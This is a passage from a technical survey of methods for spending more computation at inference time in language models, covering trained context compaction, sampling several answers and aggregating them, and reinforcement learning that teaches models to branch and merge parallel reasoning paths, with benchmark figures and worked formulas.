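|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no compaction | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| Starting model, with compaction | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary PPO, no compaction | 58.3% | 20.2% |
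| Ordinary PPO, compaction added afterwards | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| CompactionRL, summaries left out of the loss | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL scored 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points higher than the starting model with compaction. The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gained 5.5 and 6.7 points, reaching 56.0% and 20.2%. Adding compaction after ordinary PPO lowered both of the smaller model's scores, so developers can't assume that a model trained in one context window will work well with summaries.

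Token-level normalization mattered most. Without it, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.0% and 21.3%, almost the same as the starting model. Without the cross-segment correction, it scored 63.0% and 22.5%. The evidence for training the summaries is weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the 1.9-point difference is about four of the 200 tasks. The starting model was a version of GLM-4.5-Air that Li and colleagues had already trained on runs by the newer GLM-4.7, not the public release.

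The skill seems to depend on the harness. With a 160,000-token window and no compaction, the CompactionRL model scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained for that window scored 64.0%. Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, but they give no figures for its effect on that model. Three of the five researchers did the work as interns at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

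### RECAP

Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) object that a final reward supervises summaries only indirectly. The agent gets no reward for a good summary if it makes a serious mistake fifty turns later, and gets full reward despite a bad one if it happens to recover. Their method, RECAP, is based on the principle that an agent should act after compaction as it would have with the full history.

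To measure this, the agent continues from the summary as usual. The training then computes how probable each token it wrote would have been for the same model with the earlier context still in place. The distortion D is the average over these tokens of

log [p(token | summary) / p(token | full history)]

A summary earns a higher reward if it has less distortion than summaries from the same compaction step in other attempts at the same task. Comparing the model's token probabilities with the summary and with the full history also trains the actions that follow the summary. If a token had a probability of 0.6 with the summary but only 0.1 with the full history, it gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and becomes less likely. This moves the model's behavior with the summary toward its behavior with the full history. Training adds both signals, with a small weight, to the usual reward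 for success, and needs no extra rollouts.

Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. RECAP scored 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% and 46.8% for GRPO with the final reward alone. It also made fewer tool calls. GRPO with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored higher, at 63.8% and 55.5%.

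The gain on BrowseComp-Plus is not much larger than the spread between evaluations, which had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for RECAP. On SWE-bench Verified, the result depended on the weight given to the new signals, and two of the four weights that Jiang and colleagues tried did no better than GRPO. The reward for summaries alone lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus by 1.5 points and raised it on SWE-bench Verified by 1.1. The larger gains came only when training also covered the actions after the summary, so the results support the combined method better than they support the objection about summaries.

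The principle has two weaknesses. First, if the full history contains mistakes that mislead the agent, a summary that preserves the agent's behaviour also preserves their influence, and only the final reward counteracts it. Second, at the second compaction, the "full history" already contains the first summary. Any fact the first summary lost is missing from both sides of the comparison, so the distortion score can't measure the loss.

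Jiang and colleagues compared RECAP with GRPO but not with CompactionRL's critic, so it is unclear which method is better or whether they would work well together. Both teams trained with at most three compactions per run. Jiang and colleagues also tested their agents with a 16,000-token window, which allowed up to seven compactions, fewer than the eleven in the example above.

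## Sampling several answers and choosing among them

A long run puts all its computation into one trajectory, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A system can also make several independent attempts at the same task, but picking out the right answer is then often harder than generating it in at least one of them.

### Producing the candidates

The model first writes N answers to the same question, each without access to the others. An aggregation step then turns them into one answer.

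The answers differ because a language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Developers control the randomness mainly through a setting called temperature. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it draws that token with a probability proportional to

pᵢ^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1 it draws them in those proportions, and at 0.6 the more likely token's share rises to about 91%. Near 0 the model writes almost the same answer every time, so N attempts help little more than one. A high temperature makes the answers more varied, but it also makes the model more likely to pick an improbable token that leads to an error.

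Two other settings exclude improbable tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a temperature of 0.6 with k = 20 and p = 0.95. A builder can get more variety by changing the prompt between attempts or using several models.

### Turning the candidates into one answer

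Majority voting returns the most frequent answer. If a₁ to a_N are the final answers, the vote picks the answer a with the largest value of

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where each term is 1 if attempt i ended in a and 0 if it didn't. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) treats a single attempt as the special case N = 1. Voting costs almost nothing beyond the attempts themselves, but the harness has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a name and rarely possible for a report.

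Best-of-N selection uses a verifier to score each candidate and returns the one with the highest score. For a program, the score can be the number of tests it passes. Where no exact check exists, developers can train a reward model to predict how good an answer is. Weighted voting combines scoring with voting by counting each candidate's vote in proportion to its score.

A generative aggregator is a model that reads all the candidates and writes a new answer. It can handle open-ended work and combine good parts of several attempts, but it can also add mistakes of its own, and the candidates have to fit in its context window. For agents that search for information, *TRACE* (2026) compares the evidence across all the finished searches but returns one of the existing answers instead of writing a new one.

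### Having a right answer and picking it

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4 and five attempts, this gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Someone with a perfect verifier would get the right answer that often. Now suppose there is no verifier and the question has only two possible answers. The vote is right only if three, four or five of the attempts are right, which has a probability of

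10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 32%

Voting does worse here than a single attempt, which would be right 40% of the time. With p = 0.6, voting is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt. The table extends the example to other values of p and to 25 attempts.

| Chance that one attempt is right | At least one of 5 is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 25 is right |
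|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% |

More attempts raise pass@k whenever p is above zero. They make the vote more accurate only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Otherwise, they make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other, which can be less than a majority. If all the wrong answers differed from one another, two right answers out of five would win, and the vote at p = 0.4 would be right at least 66% of the time. This may partly explain why voting helped o1 much more on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond.

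A verifier is most useful when right answers are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a learned verifier with voting on Countdown, a number puzzle, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, the verifier cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K questions where most attempts were right, it picked a right answer less often than voting did (92.7% against 99.7%), because it sometimes chose a wrong answer over the correct majority.

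A model that reads the candidates may get some of both benefits. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model wrote 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions, and a second stage read the attempts and gave a new answer. When more than half of the attempts were right, the second stage answered correctly over 98% of the time. It also answered correctly in many cases where fewer than half were right.

### Why averages mislead

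The pass@k formula applies to one task with one success rate, so pass@k for a whole test should be calculated for each task and then averaged. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks in a test and never on the other half. Ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass@10 is about 50%, and a thousand attempts would barely raise it. Applying the formula to the average success rate, or pass@1, of 30% would wrongly give a pass@10 of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

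An average score can hide the effect of voting. If a model is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, a single attempt scores 50% on average. On questions with two possible answers, taking the majority answer from five attempts raises accuracy to 99% on the first half and lowers it to 1% on the second. The average is still 50%, even though voting made the result on each task more predictable.

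Wang and colleagues found both kinds of task in real data. They measured how accuracy on each question changed with the number of samples. For some questions it stayed at 0 or 1. For others it rose towards 1 or fell towards 0, and some showed no clear trend.

### Samples that add nothing

Developers usually sample the same number of answers, N, for every question in a test. Wang and colleagues asked how many each question needs. They tested all 84 combinations of four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, seven sets of questions, and three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a reward model and a hypothetical perfect verifier. For every question they generated 256 answers, then repeatedly drew N of them at random to estimate the accuracy for each N up to 128.

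Wang and colleagues defined a question's optimal N as the smallest number of samples that gives its highest accuracy, and a test's optimal N as the smallest number that gives the highest average accuracy. A question's utilization is its own optimal N divided by the test's. If a test does best with 64 samples and one question needs only 4, that question's utilization is 4/64, or about 6%. The average utilization was below 1 in 79 of the 84 combinations, and in all but one of those it was about a half or less. For Qwen3-4B with voting on MATH500, a set of competition problems, it was 0.06. They call this the overscaling curse. It happens because a few questions keep improving up to a high N, which raises the N used for all the others.

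The measure somewhat overstates the waste. The optimal N is 1 both for questions the model always gets right and for those it always gets wrong, so a test with many such questions will show low utilization however carefully the developer chooses N. In addition, no one can know the optimal N exactly before sampling.

Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict N from the model's internal state after it has read the question and before it writes anything. With Qwen3-4B, this cut the total time to between 40% and 79% of what the fixed N took, depending on the test, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also tried four methods that generate answers in small batches and stop when the results look settled. These took longer than the fixed N in 27 of 28 comparisons, because stopping to check after each small batch left the graphics processor partly idle. The processor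 can generate many answers at once, and a batch of 128 took only two to three times as long as a single answer. Someone who pays by the token may still prefer to stop early, since fewer samples cost less even when they take longer.

### Writing a new answer from the candidates

A generative aggregator can produce a better answer than any of the candidates it receives, which voting and best-of-N selection can't do. The clearest measurement of this is in *KARL* (2026), which describes a search agent that the software company Databricks trained from GLM-4.5-Air. The agent makes N independent searches. The same model then receives the N answers, without the searches behind them, and can search again before writing the final answer.

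On PMBench, a test about a company's internal notes, the aggregator received five candidate answers and produced a better one than any of them in 23.7% of cases. Databricks built this test itself, and it has only 57 questions. A full answer contains about ten separate facts on average, so an aggregator can beat every candidate just by merging incomplete lists. On a question with a single right answer, it would have to find the answer that all the candidates missed.

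Databricks also measured how the gain depends on the number of attempts. The agent's average score over six tests was 58.9 with one attempt, 64.1 with three, 67.5 with ten and 68.1 with twenty. Three attempts gave more than half of the total gain, and ten gave nearly all of it. With ten attempts, the agent matched Claude Opus 4.6's score and cost about a third less per question.

Databricks could also use voting on BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer is a short fact. It trained a value model to estimate a search's chance of success at every step, and used it both to choose between next steps and to weight the votes at the end. A version of the agent specialised for this test scored 59.6% with one ordinary attempt and 70.4% with 17 guided searches and a weighted vote. Weighted voting did better than both plain voting and taking the answer from the search with the highest value-model score,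 so the value model's scores and the agreement among searches evidently provided different information.

#### Aggregating in rounds

An aggregator can use only a limited number of candidates well in one context. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) get around this limit by aggregating repeatedly. Their method starts with N candidates and produces N new ones each round. To produce each new candidate, it draws K of the current ones at random and has the model write an improved solution from them. The process repeats for a total of T rounds, after which the method picks one candidate at random or takes a vote.

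With N = 16 and K = 4, a candidate in the second round draws on four of the original attempts, and one in the third round can draw on all sixteen. The method needs no verifier, but relies on the model to identify sound steps by comparing several attempts. The model can reuse a correct step from a solution that ended in a wrong answer. With K = 1, the method would be ordinary self-revision, and even K = 2 performed much better than K = 1.

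On the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids, Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.8% alone and 59.3% with ten rounds of this method. The second score beat that of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own parallel-thinking model, at about a tenth of the cost. The method generates around 160 solutions per puzzle, so some of the gain over a single attempt comes from using much more computation. Venkatraman and colleagues report that the method also beat purely parallel and purely sequential methods in separate tests with a small open model.

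The main risk is that the candidates become too alike. Every round spreads the reasoning that several candidates share, including shared mistakes. A population much larger than K preserves variety, but good ideas then take more rounds to spread. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at aggregation. They addressed this by including the combining step in training.

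#### Training on the candidates

In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a small set of parameters to the model and briefly train them on eight attempts at the question, instead of placing those attempts in the context. The adapted model then answers from the question alone. Wu and colleagues train the parameters' starting values beforehand so that this brief training leads to good final answers.

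They tested it with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, mostly on questions where at most three of the eight attempts were right. On those questions, the smaller model averaged 35.4% across ten tests with the new method. Voting gave 22.7% with eight attempts and 22.6% with 18, which took 1.5 times as much computation as the new method. This selection puts voting at a disadvantage because it excludes questions on which most attempts agree on the right answer.

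The system could also give right answers when all eight attempts were wrong, but in those cases the same models scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher on average when they ignored the attempts and reasoned afresh for up to 16,000 tokens. When up to three of the attempts were right, the system scored higher than the single long attempt, by 7 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether aggregators follow the reasoning in the candidates or just count the answers. They took questions where most attempts were right and swapped the final answers between right and wrong attempts, without changing the reasoning. This should have had little effect on an aggregator that relied on the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a model that simply read the attempts and by up to 64 for one trained to aggregate them, but by only 5 to 17 points for the new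 system. The models are small, and a larger aggregator may follow the reasoning more closely. But a generative aggregator that scores well on ordinary questions may be using more compute to do little more than take a majority vote, and this test is an easy way to check.

### Parallel and sequential sampling

The alternative to independent attempts is to show the model its earlier answer and ask for another. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that this usually works worse, although in principle it should work better because the later attempt has more information. They tested three explanations for the gap.

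The mathematics experiments used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. In the parallel condition, the final answer was chosen by vote among independent answers. In the sequential condition, the model answered up to eight times in a row and was given either all its earlier answers or only the latest. The programming experiments used 167 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks, and parallel programs were selected by the number of tests they passed. Parallel sampling did better than sequential answering in both fields when the number of answers was the same.

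Only the parallel condition had an aggregation step, which could have explained its advantage, so Gu and colleagues applied the same vote or selection to the sequential answers. This narrowed the gap for programs, because some chains had started with a correct program and then broken it, but did not close it. They also tested whether longer context could explain the gap by putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash still solved about 63% of the problems in one attempt, much as it did without the extra text.

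The best-supported explanation is that models explore too little once an earlier answer is in their context. They wrote much less reasoning in later rounds and often repeated themselves. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth answers both assumed that the sums of cubes were evenly spread, and both gave 147 instead of the correct 735. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote independently had an average text similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.96 for programs it wrote sequentially. This fits the evidence in earlier sections that models tend to continue mistakes already in their context.

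Better feedback removed much of sequential sampling's disadvantage. Gu and colleagues gave the models the error messages from all the tests, including the hidden ones that decide whether a program is correct. Sequential sampling then caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model. Real users rarely have such complete tests, so the result shows what sequential sampling could achieve with a very good verifier.

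The comparison is based on the number of answers rather than tokens, and the sequential chains used less computation per answer because the models reasoned less in later rounds. That may account for some of the gap. Gu and colleagues finished the experiments before September 2025, and newer models may be better at reconsidering an earlier answer.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without written reasoning to a single attempt with it, using two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and public tests to choose among the programs. Neither approach was consistently better, and the differences in accuracy were small. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the eight attempts came within 0.2 points of the reasoning attempt and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, a similar set, the reasoning attempt scored 1.3 points higher and was faster. On LiveCodeBench, the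 eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher and used about the same resources.

### How many attempts, and when to make one longer

The choice of N depends first on how the system will pick an answer. With a check that wrong answers rarely pass, the pass@k formula gives the number directly. To have a probability s of at least one success, a builder needs

N = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

For s = 0.9 and p = 0.2, that comes to 10.3, so 11 attempts are needed. p should be the success rate on the hardest tasks worth paying for, since using the average over all tasks leads to the error described above. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

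Without such a check, the best approach is a trial on a few dozen typical tasks with known answers. The builder makes 16 or more attempts at each task, estimates the accuracy of the vote or aggregator for N = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stops doubling N when the gain no longer justifies the cost. Wang and colleagues set their upper limit by doubling N in this way, and accuracy levelled off by N = 128 for most combinations. Databricks saw little gain after ten attempts. Because these results differ so much, a trial is safer than a standard number, but Databricks' figures suggest starting with about three to ten attempts when a model writes the final answer. If accuracy falls as N grows, the builder needs a better verifier before drawing more samples.

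More independent attempts are better when their answers differ, some are right, and the system can pick out the right ones. A longer attempt makes more sense when every short one fails, or when each step brings new information, such as an error message from a test. Wu and colleagues' results on all-wrong attempts support the first case, and Gu and colleagues' experiment with complete feedback supports the second. If a retry has no new information, the earlier answers matter less than the number of retries. Gu and colleagues found that showing Gemini 2.5 Flash its previous programs could help when it had one more attempt, but fresh attempts did better when it had several.

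Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that a model can answer in minutes, and much of it from small open models. For an agent that works for ten hours, a second attempt takes another ten hours of computation, and none of these experiments compares a second attempt with letting the first run continue. A cautious developer could start several short attempts, test what each has produced, and use the remaining computation to continue the most promising one. The independent attempts could then explore different approaches early, when abandoning a wrong one wastes little computation.

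## Training a model to branch and merge its reasoning

When a system samples several complete answers, every attempt starts from the beginning, even if only one step near the end is difficult. A developer can instead train the model to branch into several paths partway through its reasoning, merge them and continue. This can raise accuracy, because the model can try a second approach or check a result. It can also shorten the wait, because a processor can generate several paths at once.

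The time saved depends on how much of the work falls inside parallel blocks. Suppose a share f of the tokens lies in blocks of K equally long paths, and running the paths together slows none of them down. The speed-up is then

1 / (1 − f + f/K)

If half of the tokens are in blocks of two parallel paths, the speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, so the wait falls by a quarter. The number of tokens stays the same. The wait falls by less if one path is much longer than the other, because the model can't merge them until the longer one is finished.

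### Parallel-R1

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, but ordinary language models almost never write in parallel paths. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to teach their model, Parallel-R1, the format before they could reward its use. The format has three pairs of markers, which enclose the whole parallel block, each path inside it, and the summary that follows.

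To collect examples, they prompted a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to solve problems in this format. It produced valid blocks for about 84% of 7,472 school math problems from GSM8K, but for none of 17,916 harder problems from DAPO. The team first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate the GSM8K examples. This step, known as a cold start, was meant to teach the format rather than the mathematics.

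Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, both with GRPO. The first used the same school problems and gave an answer +1 if it was right and contained at least one parallel block, and −1 otherwise. The second used the DAPO problems and rewarded only correctness, so the model could stop branching where it didn't help.

In this version, a path can still draw on the text of the paths before it. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version with a mask that hides the paths from one another until the summary. The first stage of reinforcement learning cut the masked version's average score from 47.1% to 38.5%, so they left that stage out and compared three rewards. One counted only correctness, and another rewarded parallel blocks throughout. The third alternated between the two, counting only correctness in eight of every ten training steps. In the other two steps, a right answer earned 1.2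 with a parallel block and 1.0 without one.

The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH).

| Training | Answers with a parallel block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0% | 45.1% |
| Parallel-R1, paths visible to each other | 27.3% | 48.9% |
| Parallel-R1, paths hidden, correctness reward | 13.6% | 47.1% |
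| Parallel-R1, paths hidden, alternating reward | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Parallel-R1, paths hidden, parallel blocks rewarded throughout | 80.3% | 43.5% |

The best version scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the sequentially trained model. The paper's headline gain of 8.4% is the same difference relative to the sequential score. Branching more often did not improve the answers, and the model rewarded for branching throughout training did worse than the sequential one.

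During training, the parallel blocks moved towards the end of the answer. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from using the parallel paths to look for a solution to using them to check one the model had already found in a single line of reasoning. Their measurement covers only the position of the blocks, and they illustrate the change of purpose with two examples.

Parallel paths may also help as a temporary training aid. In another experiment, the team used the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarded only correctness. The model branched less over time, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising and peaked at 25.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best version in the table. Because 25.6% is the highest point on a curve measured on 30 problems, it probably overstates the method's benefit. If the effect is real, some of the benefit of branching comes from training on varied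 solutions, and a developer could keep that benefit in a model that answers sequentially.

### Native Parallel Reasoner

Parallel-R1 learned its format from another model's examples, but in *Native Parallel Reasoner* (NPR), Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model produce its own examples. Each parallel block in NPR starts with a list of one-sentence plans. The model then carries out each plan in a separate step and ends the block with a conclusion that compares the steps.

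When the team required this format of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without first training the model to use it, its score on AIME 2025 fell from 47.5% to 17.5%. They instead introduced the format in three stages, using the same 8,000 mathematics problems in each.

In the first stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were correct and properly formatted. The resulting model only imitated parallel work, since it still wrote the steps one after another and each step could draw on the earlier ones. In the second stage, this model answered the problems many times, and the team discarded every wrong or malformed answer. They then trained the original model on the rest, with a mask that hid the steps of a block from each other. This is self-distillation, because the training examples come from a version of the same model. In the third stage, the model ran the steps at the same time, and reinforcement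 learning rewarded correct answers.

For the last stage, Wu, Liu and colleagues changed the training algorithm and called the result Parallel-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO). Ordinary methods such as GRPO compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the slightly older model that wrote the answer. If the ratio moves too far from 1, they clip it, and the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping can hit the markers that open and close branches, and the model then fails to learn the structure. PAPO removes the clipping and the ratio, and uses only answers that the current model has just written. The update then follows

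the average over all tokens of Aᵢ × ∇ log p(token)

where ∇ log p(token) is the change to the model's parameters that would make the token more probable.

PAPO also changes the advantage Aᵢ. It still subtracts the average reward for the same question, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead of the group of answers to that question. Suppose seven of eight answers are right and earn +1, while one is wrong and earns −1. The average is 0.75 and the group's standard deviation is 0.66, so GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of about −2.6. If half of the answers in the batch are right, the batch's standard deviation is 1 and PAPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of −1.75. Questions for which nearly all answers earn the same reward therefore have less influence under PAPO.

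The engine that ran the model also needed repairs. Branches share the stored results of processing the text before them, and under heavy load the original engine sometimes released the same piece of memory twice, which corrupted the context. It also counted only the longest branch towards the token limit, so a run with many branches could far exceed the limit. The rebuilt engine clears and reassigns memory before running out, counts the tokens of every branch, and rejects invalid layouts before any branch opens.

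The abstract reports gains of up to 24.5 percentage points and speed-ups of up to 4.6 times. The largest gain was for Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, whose average on eight tests rose from 39.9% to 64.4%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a stronger starting model, improved only from 63.7% to 65.0%. A sequentially trained version scored 62.0%, 3 points below the parallel one, but it had also fallen below its own starting model, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

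The 4.6 is a ratio of generation speeds on AIME 2025, where NPR wrote 2,980 tokens per second and the sequential version wrote 647. On AMC 2023 the ratio was 2.9. Neither ratio measures how long the model takes to answer. If the parallel model wrote 4.6 times as many tokens per second but needed twice as many in total, it would finish only 2.3 times as fast.

NPR branched on every test problem, while an earlier parallel model, Multiverse-32B, branched on 46% to 76% of problems, depending on the test. Wu, Liu and colleagues count NPR's higher rate as a strength, but it isn't clearly one, because Parallel-R1 did best when it branched on about a quarter of problems. A model that always branches will also branch on questions it could answer in one line.

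### ThreadWeaver

*ThreadWeaver* is designed mainly to shorten the wait for an answer without losing accuracy. It is also meant to run on ordinary inference engines, so that a company could use it without the kind of rebuilding that NPR required. It arranges the model's practice runs as a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share that beginning. Each path is then another continuation of a shared text, which any engine can produce. The reinforcement learning rewards both right answers and effective use of parallel paths.

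ThreadWeaver, built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 71.9% on six mathematics tests, about the same as sequential reasoning models of similar size. It cut token latency by a factor of up to 1.53, which at best would shorten a one-minute answer to about 39 seconds. By the formula above, a model with blocks of two equal paths would need about 70% of its tokens inside those blocks to reach the 1.53 figure.

ThreadWeaver therefore gives faster answers at equal accuracy, while the evidence for Parallel-R1 is about accuracy. NPR's results show a small gain in accuracy over sequential training and a large gain in tokens per second. Builders have little reason to adopt ThreadWeaver if they need higher accuracy, or Parallel-R1 if they need faster answers.

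### When the paths say the same thing

Parallel paths add little if they contain the same reasoning in different words. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) retrained Parallel-R1 and examined 1,156 of its parallel blocks, each with two paths. GPT-5-mini compared the paths on their approach, structure, mathematical technique, style and overall strategy. It gave 61.81% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

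In one example, the model had to count the complex numbers z for which z⁵ equals the conjugate of z. If θ is the angle of z, the nonzero solutions must satisfy 6θ = 2πk for a whole number k. That gives six solutions, and zero makes seven. The model made an algebra error before the parallel block and wrote 7θ instead of 6θ. Both paths reused the wrong equation and arrived at eight, and the model treated their agreement as confirmation in its summary.

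This casts doubt on the idea that late parallel blocks check the answer, because two paths that copy an earlier line will nearly always agree with that line, even if it is wrong.

Qian and colleagues trace the problem to the reward, which depends only on the final answer and gives no credit for using a second approach. All paths come from the same model, and training strengthens whichever approach is most reliable, so every path tends towards it. The researchers do not claim that collapse is inevitable. The 61.81% comes from one AI judge and one reproduction of one small model, though they did read through the judge's explanations.

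Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small reward for paths that start differently:

R = correctness + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × diversity

The extra terms apply in only two of every ten training steps, to keep the push for variety from reducing accuracy. Diversity is the share of path pairs whose first tokens differ. Only the first token counts because everything later in a path depends on it. A reward based on the words of the whole path did worse than no diversity reward, probably because a model can earn it by rewording the same argument or lengthening one path.

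With DPT, the share of words that differed between paths rose from a little over half to about 90%. Accuracy changed far less, averaging 46.4% on single attempts across the four mathematics tests, compared with 45.4% for the reproduced Parallel-R1 with hidden paths and 44.6% for sequential GRPO. Parallel-R1 therefore beat sequential training by less than one point in the reproduction, compared with two to four in the original. Training settings may explain some of the difference, since Qian and colleagues used batches half as large.

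The gap between the methods was wider outside mathematics. On the programming test HumanEval, DPT scored 69.5%, Parallel-R1 67.1% and sequential GRPO 61.0%.

Parallel-R1 also did worse than sequential GRPO when each model answered every AIME 2025 problem 256 times, getting at least one right answer on 50.9% of problems compared with GRPO's 56.0%. DPT reached 57.0%, but its one-point lead over GRPO means little because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. DPT's single-attempt accuracy fell when it opened four paths instead of two, on all three tests that compared them.

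A different first token is weak evidence of a different idea, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. In the DPT model's solution to the complex-number problem, one path starts with the algebra of r⁵ = r, where r is the distance of z from zero, and the other starts with its geometry. Both derive r⁴ = 1 and conclude that r is 0 or 1. The model got the right total because it correctly handled the angle after the block, which neither path had examined.

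The efficiency results are also mixed for the parallel models, which took less time per problem but used more tokens for each problem they solved. DPT took 0.68 seconds per problem, Parallel-R1 0.71 and sequential GRPO 0.78. Per solved problem, GRPO used 3,544 tokens, DPT 3,785 and Parallel-R1 4,004. Combined with the tokens used per problem, these figures imply that GRPO solved about half of the problems in this efficiency test and the parallel models about 42%. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy results and suggests that the ranking depends on the mix of problems or the stage of training.

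### Planning the paths in advance

Instead of rewarding different openings, a developer can have the model plan its approaches before it pursues any of them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, start from information theory. Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much the paths P₁ to P_N reveal about the right answer Y to a question Q. The total is the sum of what each path adds to the ones before it:

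I(P₁, …, P_N; Y | Q) = Σᵢ I(Pᵢ; Y | P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Q)

If the fifth path repeats the first four, its term is close to zero. Guo and colleagues call this information saturation and consider it the main limit on parallel thinking.

As evidence of saturation, Guo and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter model on a hard competition set. The share of questions with at least one right answer kept rising, while the accuracy of a majority vote levelled off after about 20 answers. These curves don't establish saturation, because majority-vote accuracy also levels off when the attempts are fully independent but the right answer is in the minority. The first curve kept rising because later answers solved questions that earlier ones had missed. The mathematics is also loose, since it treats the right answer, Y, as fixed by the question, which would leave no uncertainty for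 the paths to reduce. The argument works only if Y stands for what the model doesn't know.

In outline-guided path exploration (OPE), the model writes four short outlines one after another, so it can make each different from the earlier ones, and then follows each outline in a separate path. After a cold start, training alternates between writing outlines and following them. For 70 steps it rewards a set of outlines according to how often paths based on them reach the right answer, and then for 65 steps it rewards the paths. The cycle repeats once.

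The table compares OPE with four independent paths. Both use Qwen3-8B-Base, and the scores are averages over six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

| How the answer is chosen | Independent paths | OPE |
|---|---|---|
| One path at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Majority vote | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Summary by Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Right if any path is right | 47.2% | 50.6% |

Most of the improvement in voting also appears when the system picks one path at random, so the outlines evidently made the individual paths better, and greater variety can explain only part of the gain. OPE produced 27.6 different answers per question in 256 samples, compared with 23.5. It was worse than independent paths before reinforcement learning, and its voting result on AIME 2025 was still worse afterwards.

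The reward for outlines does not prevent them from collapsing as the paths did, because it averages the success rates of all four. If the best outline succeeds 60% of the time and the other three 40%, the set receives a reward of 0.45, while four copies of the best would receive 0.60. The variety has to come from the cold-start examples and from the model's ability to see what it has already proposed.

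### Training the generator and the aggregator together

Parallel systems that write several complete answers and then combine them face the same problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, introduces ParaGator, in which a single model writes the candidates and merges them. Earlier methods trained only the merging step, on candidates written in advance by a fixed model. ParaGator trains both steps at once, rewarding the candidates as a set, by pass@k, and the merged answer only if it is right, by pass@1.

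For the candidates, the model writes a group of answers to a question. Let μ be the share of all possible sets of k answers from this group that contain at least one right answer. The advantage of an answer is then

A = (share of the sets including this answer that contain a right one) − μ

Suppose two of eight answers are right and k = 4. Of the 70 possible sets of four, 55 contain a right answer, so μ is 0.79. Every set that includes a right answer succeeds, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.21. A wrong answer is in a set with a right one 71% of the time, so its advantage is −0.07. Under the ordinary reward, without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.

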